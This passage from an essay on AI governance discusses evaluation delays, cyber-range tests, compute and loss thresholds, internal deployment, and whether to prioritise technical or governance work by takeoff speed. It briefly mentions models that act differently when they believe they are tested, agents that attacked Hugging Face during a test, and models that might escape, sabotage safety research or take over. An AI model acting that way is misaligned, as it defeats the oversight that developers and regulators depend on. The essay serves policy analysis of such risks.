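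METR (2026) called this evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion. By then METR had tested the model, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated any important area of research. Evidence from the lack of such reports accumulates only after release, so it is useful if the next model is a year away but much less so if the next model is already finished.

AISI tests models' hacking ability with "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model.

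AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes one, a network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through it, but by 1 December both Astra models had succeeded in every completed run. AISI had expected the range to last "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

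The Zero Energy range was easier to attack than a real company's network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that nobody was defending it, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that AISI tested the model without its usual safeguards. Those are good reasons to doubt that customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a bank. Even so, the range is unlikely to help compare the next two models, because both will probably get full marks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, so its true success rate on this network is very likely above 75%, but that result doesn't show how much harder a network would have to be to stop it.

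AISI's estimate of the pace has also changed quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought the length of hacking tasks that models could do was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Suppose evaluators take six months to build a test with tasks eight times as long as models can manage when the work begins. Models would catch up with the test 18 months after it was finished at the slower rate, but in about eight months at the faster one.

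Some tests also understate what models can do, because evaluators limit how many tokens (short pieces of text) a model can read and write while it works. No model finished The Last Ones until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens, twelve times the limit it used for its 4.7-month estimate. The limit cuts off the longest tasks first, which matter most here. AI companies can let their models use far more. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that these companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power on their own AIs as the public does.

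Evaluators can solve part of this with money. Longer tests and bigger budgets mostly take engineering, and GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy cost only about $50. Testing judgement is harder, because a computer can check whether a model has broken into a network, but experts may need weeks to decide whether its research idea was good. Evaluators need better ways to grade such work, and finding them is a technical research problem.

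### Noticing a threshold too late

Even a good measurement can come after the model has passed the danger threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the danger that its models might greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this is a doubling of pace, which Cotra thought the company had already reached.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later. At 1.9 times the old pace, models improve as much in that time as they used to in about seven months.

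The public and private versions of Anthropic's report gave different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the public version that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two, while its central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

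The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either the company's or the evaluator's estimate. If the best estimate is 1.97 and the standard error is 0.3, there is about a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. A rule that applies only once a company is confident it has crossed the line would not yet take effect. OpenAI was more cautious with Astra, strengthening its precautions when it couldn't rule out the higher level. That approach produces more false alarms, but it doesn't let a company avoid precautions because its evidence is poor.

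Companies could also set the threshold lower to allow for delay. Suppose the speed-up from AI doubles every six months and takes four months to confirm. A company that waits for evidence of a twofold speed-up will respond when the actual speed-up is about 3.2-fold. To respond when it is twofold, the company would have to set the threshold at about 1.26-fold.

Nobody can currently distinguish a 1.26-fold speed-up from no speed-up with much confidence. METR's analyses of Anthropic's scores disagreed by far more than that difference, even with much more data than outsiders usually get. An earlier threshold therefore needs better measurement, which is technical work. Anthropic's policy avoids some of the delay because its threshold also applies if the company *expects* progress to be twice as fast, as Cotra notes. But this requires the company to be willing to act on its own forecast.

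### Dangerous before release

Companies use new models in their own research for months before anyone else can try them. If a model helps build its successor during that time, a test before release comes after one of the most important things the model does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test, so even that test came too late to prevent harm.

Some models may never be released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer think the strongest can be released safely. They are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones. The report relies on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but some of its claims have public support. For example, an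 unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

Withholding these models would protect the public from customers who might misuse them, but it wouldn't protect anyone from a model that escapes, sabotages the company's safety research or speeds up the development of something more dangerous. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same point to Mills, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company could follow a release policy perfectly, withhold its most dangerous model, and still use thousands of copies of it to design the next one.

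Anthropic reviews a model before using it internally. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These measures cover some of the period that release tests miss, although the state learns only what the company found. The law also applies only to frontier models, which it defines by computing power.

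### Rules that count computing power

Legislators often decide which AI models to regulate by the number of calculations used in training, because they can't test every model. Developers know this number in advance and can't lower it by making a model do badly on a test. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk".

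But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to Kaplan (2026) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes reinforcement learning and that many of the models used considerably less. So these models fall below the American thresholds even though the laws count every stage of training.

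SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic. One commenter replied to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos, may well exceed 10²⁶ operations of training compute. A company that has trained one such model counts as a frontier developer, and if its revenue is above $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework. But many of the law's duties apply only to models above the compute threshold. If a smaller Claude deceived its developers in a dangerous way, Anthropic might not have to report it, even if that Claude was the most capable model in the world when it was released.

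Europe's lower threshold probably catches most of these models for now. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. If AI made methods improve two and a half times as fast, which is within the range Cotra estimates, the same drop would take about ten months. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but somebody first has to notice that they are dangerous.

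This is also a problem for international agreements. backslashN describes a proposal called Plan A, under which developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would watch every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If dangerous use takes less computing power than the inspectors expect, they may have to watch many more clusters, and publishing the algorithms could help somebody they aren't watching.

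Lowering the threshold would catch more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Regulators could instead cover every model developed by a company with enough revenue or total computing power. That would include internal models, and regulators wouldn't have to change the threshold each time training became more efficient. It could still miss a small company that made a major discovery.

Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Researchers often express it as perplexity:

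$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. A model that gives the right token a one-in-eight chance every time has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight options. A better model has a lower perplexity. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would commit not to go below a shared perplexity limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

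Pretraining loss, unlike computing power, reflects improvements in pretraining methods, so a more efficient company would reach a limit on loss sooner. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A company could stop pretraining at the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make the model much better at hacking or research. Kaplan wants to develop shared measures with OpenAI, and says a complete set of rules would have to make up for the drawbacks of a loss limit.

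### Testing during training

Measures like loss are available long before a model is finished, so they are useful even if they are a poor basis for a legal limit. The Frontier Model Forum suggests tracking perplexity on scientific or technical text during training. A developer could also run a few quick benchmark questions on each partly trained version and start more expensive tests when the scores approach a threshold. A developer that already knows which safeguards to use can then have them ready before staff start using the model.

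Testing early versions of a model works only if they give some idea of what the finished model will do. A model may do badly on a test before fine-tuning and well afterwards. Anthropic also says its risk assessment is limited because dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. Researchers need better ways to predict these changes, because a developer that checks every week can still miss an ability that appears in the days after its last check. Testing earlier also means running a potentially dangerous model before its safeguards are ready, so the test environment has to be secure.

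Models may also behave differently when they think people are testing them, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent this.

### Evaluators who stay

Outside evaluators would notice more if they worked inside companies all year. METR staff wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) using only the August report. A reviewer who sees only the report can find weak reasoning but is unlikely to find evidence that the company overlooked. Anthropic also had the right to block publication of the review or redact it, though it did neither.

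METR learned much more during its eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It could date models by when most employees got access, which shows the pace of progress better than release dates do. But Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It could examine their scores but couldn't run its own tests for anything the scores missed.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment staff. This requires little new science. The hard questions are mostly about contracts, such as whether evaluators can test unreleased models, whether the company can end their access after an embarrassing finding, and who decides what they can publish. A regulator allowed to read the unredacted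 version of METR's assessment could check the reasoning without revealing Anthropic's methods to its rivals.

Evaluators working inside the lab would reduce delays, but they couldn't make an easy test informative. Even if METR had worked at Anthropic since January, it would still have had too few long tasks to test Mythos Preview properly.

### Reporting how far research is automated

Companies can also report what AI is doing in their own research, without waiting for a formal test. Anthropic proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. It estimates that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. A regulator who saw those two figures would have had good reason to investigate that summer, even without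 test results. A regulator who received only annual reports could have missed the entire rise.

Anthropic's estimate is based on ratings by its own models, so an outside evaluator should check a sample of the projects by hand. Companies would also have to agree on what it means for AI to "lead" a piece of work. Otherwise one company could report 26% and another 60% for the same arrangement, and a company that wanted to avoid attention could choose the stricter definition.

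The share of research that AI leads also doesn't measure how much AI speeds research up. If AI did nine-tenths of the work but every project still waited three months for the same computer chips, progress might be only slightly faster. Researchers can estimate the speed-up by giving similar projects to teams with different amounts of AI help and comparing how quickly they finish. Companies can start publishing the figures before such studies are done, and a regulator could send in evaluators if the figures rose suddenly.

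## Conditions that favour each kind of work

Takeoff speed limits how long governments have to act, but what they need to do also depends on how hard AI is to align. Alignment might come by default, because systems that succeed in ordinary training end up with values close enough to people's own. It might take effort, so that careless developers might fail to build safe systems even though careful ones could. Or it might take a mathematical proof of safety that nobody can yet produce, in which case nearly every early attempt at very powerful AI would be dangerous.

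| How alignment turns out | Task of governance in a gradual takeoff | Task of governance in a fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| It comes by default | Help people and AI systems cooperate under rules that both accept, until AI improves or replaces human institutions | Very little, because AI improves or replaces those institutions almost at once |
| It takes effort | Make sure every early human-level system goes through proper alignment, with standards written beforehand and oversight during takeoff | The same, but nearly all the work has to come before takeoff |
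| It takes proof | Stop people from building unsafe systems, and police this during takeoff while other AI work continues | Stop them before takeoff begins, by closely monitoring or limiting computing power |

Governance work is still useful if takeoff is faster or alignment is harder, but it has to be done earlier. A limit on computing power, for example, can still work in a six-month takeoff if it is already in force. So a person who expects a fast takeoff has a reason to start governance work now and to avoid projects that only become useful once takeoff is under way.

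Some delays are also much easier to remove in advance. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Officials could shorten a notice period like that in an ordinary year, but they might not have time to do so during a fast takeoff.

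The table probably understates the danger of a fast takeoff in which alignment comes by default, because the wrong people could still use AI that does what they want. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, includes one author's guesses about the risk of a coup if the United States dominates AI and no AI takes over. The risk is put at about 22% if AI can do all AI research by the end of 2027 and about 7% if that takes until 2045, partly because the later date probably means a slower takeoff. Rules about who controls the most powerful systems would therefore matter in this case too, and governments would have to make them beforehand.

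### Fast and hard may go together

The table treats the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment as separate, but they are probably correlated. A sudden jump in capability would speed up takeoff, and it could also cause the methods that controlled weaker systems to fail, as in Soares's "sharp left turn" scenario. People who expect such a jump often cite human evolution as evidence for both effects. If AI becomes good enough to do alignment research only after the jump, people would also need the dangerous system's help to make it safe.

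The speed of AI progress still need not determine how difficult alignment is. AI might advance quickly until it does almost all ordinary work, then stall for years because current methods have reached their limit. The new method that eventually replaced them could lead to either a slow or a fast takeoff. Ordinary alignment methods could even keep working after a sudden jump in capabilities, if the AI available before the jump were already good enough to do most of the necessary research.

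This shows that every cell in the table is possible, but not that they are equally likely. Suppose a fast takeoff and very hard alignment each have a 50% chance. If they are independent, there is a 25% chance of a fast takeoff in which alignment is manageable. If alignment is very hard in four out of five fast takeoffs, that chance falls to 10%. Technical research has its best opportunity in this case, where few other people have time to help and the problem can still be solved. The correlation therefore weakens the argument for aiming technical work at a fast takeoff.

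Pessimism about alignment may not weaken the case for early technical work by much. When Cotton-Barratt and Ord were asked whether it should change their advice, the reply was that it should, but only modestly, because no argument about the difficulty of the problem is very robust. Suppose the problem takes between 10 and 1,000 units of work, and each doubling within that range is equally likely to contain the finishing point. The 21st unit then has about a 1% chance of being the one that solves the problem, and the 201st about 0.1%. The 21st is therefore worth about ten times as much as the 201st, even though only the last unit solves anything. A researcher would have to be confident that the problem takes hundreds of units before dismissing the 21st as pointless.

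### When takeoff starts

People often argue that anyone worried about AI should plan for an early takeoff, because the risk is higher and fewer others will have time to help. Forethought examines this by comparing three dates by which AI might be able to do all AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date it asks how much good a given effort would do if that date were correct, which it calls leverage. (Anyone choosing a project also has to multiply by the chance that the date is correct.)

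For work on preventing an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future that people would have if a takeover were avoided. In the note's two estimates, this future would be worth 29% or 54% more with the 2035 date than with the 2027 one, mainly because power would be less likely to end up with a handful of people. On the higher estimate, the 2027 date would offer more leverage only if someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case could cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

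Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Donors are less likely to, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. If AI comes later, they have time to build organisations, and a slower takeoff might let them pay for large amounts of AI labour. So a researcher and a donor with the same forecast can have reason to choose different plans, even if both care only about alignment. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, probably have the most leverage if AI comes later still, because people are then more likely to avoid an AI takeover.

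The authors write that they could easily have ranked the dates differently if they had made these guesses on another day. The more useful lesson is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the rest of the future is likely to go well, so a large reduction in takeover risk doesn't automatically make the early date the best one to plan for.

Forethought expects a later takeoff to be slower, while *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that an early one is more likely to be slow. Both could be true, because a late date can be good evidence of a slow takeoff even if delaying AI isn't a good way to get one. If AI research turns out to take until 2045, that suggests AI is hard to improve, which would also slow the takeoff. Deliberately delaying AI until 2045 wouldn't make it any harder to improve, and the supply of chips could grow in the meantime, allowing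 a faster takeoff.

The starting date also affects which governance work to do. Supporting a candidate for state office can take a decade to produce results, while a detailed plan for using today's safety techniques is most valuable if takeoff is close. *Timelines to what?* considers someone deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy, from January 2027 to December 2028, that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. It uses the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's rough view that 15% of the total importance of decisions about AI falls before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later.

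On those figures the degree is barely worthwhile, because it gives up the 15% and adds two-fifths of 45%, which is 18%. But an extra person may matter more in the early years, when fewer people are working on the problem and it is clearer which companies and officials matter. The essay guesses that work is three times as valuable before 2029, which would make the degree a clear mistake. The essay admits that this guess may be totally wrong, but going straight to work is the better choice as long as early work is more than 1.2 times as valuable as later work.

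Slow projects can still be worth starting. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* recommends planning for a wide range of dates, and points out that a book with a one-in-five chance of arriving too late keeps 80% of its expected value. One commenter replied that most people should still focus on early dates, because work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at late dates tends to be less useful if AI comes early. That seems right for monitoring software or an emergency plan. It is less true of a new university department, which can't produce many graduates in two years.

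### Whether there is a method to require, and a government to require it

A safety method protects people only if it works and companies use it. If a method prevents half of serious failures at the companies that use it, and 40% of companies do, it prevents 20% of failures overall. Persuading or forcing another 10% of companies to adopt it would prevent another 5% of failures, while making the method ten percentage points more effective would prevent another 4%. If the method instead prevents only 10% of failures and 80% of companies use it, the same increase in adoption would prevent another 1% and the same improvement another 8%. Governance is therefore worth more when companies aren't using good methods, and research is worth more when they already use everything that works. A ban is the exception, because it can work even if nobody knows how to build safe AI.

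Governments' willingness to act also affects which technical work is worth doing. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes plans for different amounts of political will. Strong international cooperation might give researchers ten years for safety work, and a determined US government might give them one to three years. A leading company acting on its own might have two to nine months. With almost no support, a small team inside a company would have to do what it could with limited computing power. A research programme that needs five years makes sense only under the first plan. With only two to nine months, researchers would do better to focus on methods they could apply immediately and on making AI trustworthy enough to take over the rest of the work.

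*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three government strategies. If there is plenty of time, and especially if alignment is also fairly easy, the preferred strategy is for governments to regulate development together and favour trustworthy developers. If alignment is easy but powerful AI is less than five years away, it looks better for the United States and its allies to effectively nationalise their AI companies and race ahead. If alignment is very hard and time is short, the analysis supports a worldwide moratorium agreed by governments.

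The analysis also ranks the moratorium as the hardest of the three to get governments to adopt. Governance would therefore have to achieve the most in the case where governments are least likely to do what is needed. Critics pointed out that misalignment could do far more damage than a moratorium, so even a modest chance that alignment is hard might justify one. One co-author agreed that a moratorium would look better in a calculation that allowed for uncertainty about difficulty and timing, instead of assuming a particular difficulty and timing in each case.

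Because nobody knows which case is real, governments' ability to change course also matters. They can gradually tighten cooperative rules until the rules amount to a moratorium. A race between countries is much harder to reverse, because they would have to agree to stop after years of trying to beat one another.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a person can do either technical or governance work. In invented units, a year of technical work is worth 1 if takeoff is gradual and 3 if it is fast, because fewer people will do it in a fast takeoff. Governance is worth 3 if takeoff is gradual and 1 if it is fast. If $p$ is the chance of a fast takeoff, the expected values are:

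$$\text{technical} = (1-p) + 3p = 1 + 2p$$

$$\text{governance} = 3(1-p) + p = 3 - 2p$$

Governance and technical work have equal value when $p$, the chance of a fast takeoff, is 50%. Christiano put that chance at one in three in his debate with Yudkowsky, which would place governance ahead by 2.33 to 1.67. At 80%, technical work is ahead by 2.6 to 1.4.

This is the usual rule, and it leaves out the possibility that governance could slow a fast takeoff down. Suppose that doing so would add 4 to the value of governance work in the fast case, and that the attempt has a chance $s$ of succeeding. Governance is then worth $3 - 2p + 4ps$, and it is the better choice whenever

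$$p < \frac{1}{2(1-s)}$$

| Chance that slowing progress succeeds | Governance is better if the chance of a fast takeoff is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 40% | 83% |
| 50% | 100% |

If governance work has a 50% chance of success, its value is 3 regardless of how likely a fast takeoff is, and technical work matches that value only if a fast takeoff is certain. This is how someone like Yudkowsky can expect fast progress and still want policy to come first. But 50% is a generous assumption, and with a 10% chance of success the result barely differs from the usual rule.

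How much a successful rule would help matters as much as its chance of success. A rule that gained only a couple of months, as Lifland expects of a mandatory waiting period, might add 1 instead of 4. Even with a 50% chance of success, governance work would then be better only if a fast takeoff were less than about 57% likely.

A failed attempt could also do harm. In the discussion of *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, one of its authors calls a half-successful moratorium "the worst of all worlds" if alignment is feasible, because people lose the chance to build defences against unaligned or misused AI. If the harm from failure is 2 in the fast case, an even chance of success justifies governance only when a fast takeoff is less than two-thirds likely. For governance to be at least as good as alignment work however likely a fast takeoff is, its chance of success would have to be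 at least two-thirds.

Other people's choices can matter more than any of this. If a gradual takeoff draws so many people into governance that another person's work there is worth 1.5 instead of 3, technical work is better whenever a fast takeoff is more than 20% likely, assuming there is no prospect of slowing progress. A person's own abilities matter about as much. Under the same assumption, technical work is the better choice for someone who is twice as good at it as the example assumes, and no better at governance, if the chance of a fast takeoff is above one in six. Most people know more about their abilities than about the speed of takeoff, so their abilities may be the better place to start.

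### Work that is useful in most cases

Some projects, such as protecting model weights from theft, are worth doing under almost any of these assumptions. In a gradual takeoff, good security keeps dangerous models away from criminals and gives a careful company more control over when others get its methods. In a fast takeoff, it may determine whether the leader can slow down at all. If alignment comes by default, security makes an obedient and very powerful AI harder to steal.

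Monitoring computing power is similar. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log how much computing power they use and what they use it for, then publish the totals. In their example, a company uses 66% of its computing power to improve capabilities when it isn't slowing down, and 20% when it is. They argue that their basic method couldn't reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company with a 20% limit could secretly do about 30% more capability research than allowed, but it couldn't hide a return to 66%.

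A record of how companies divide their computing power is useful before anyone agrees to slow down. Anthropic already publishes some figures on this, and it expects them to shift if companies coordinate on pacing. A regulator with several years of figures can tell whether that shift happens. Monitoring would be less reliable outside the largest companies because, as backslashN fears, better algorithms may make smaller, unmonitored clusters dangerous.

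Better measures of capability help researchers decide what to test and help governments decide when a rule should take effect. Lewis finds that no scale has equal units, but these measures can still give an early warning. Kaplan notes that researchers can use pretraining loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which could give safety staff some notice.

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* suggests that governments require each company to have a different plan for each takeoff speed. A company might plan to spend a year studying a new kind of misbehaviour if progress is gradual, and to shut down its automated researchers within a day if it is sudden. Writing both plans costs little compared with training a model, and a regulator could ask to see the shutdown plan tested.

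Secrecy protects a company's methods from rivals, but it also makes outside scrutiny harder. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment, for example, are reasonable if the main danger is a rival catching up, but not if the main danger is that nobody outside the company can see how fast it is progressing.

Other choices are harder to reconcile. A commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, so people have a 1% chance of surviving if companies hold back and none if they accelerate. In the other, takeoff depends heavily on how much unused computing power and money has built up, and accelerating raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%. Accelerating gives a better average chance of survival, 25% against 3%. This result assumes that holding back barely helps in the first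 world. If it gave people a 45% chance there, the two policies would be equally good.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a similar conflict over AI modelled closely on the brain. Such an AI would probably be harder to understand and control, which would be especially bad in a fast takeoff. But being hard to understand might also make it worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. A researcher who is sure takeoff will be fast should oppose building it, while one who thinks the speed is still undecided might prefer it to a design that is easier to understand but could quickly improve itself.
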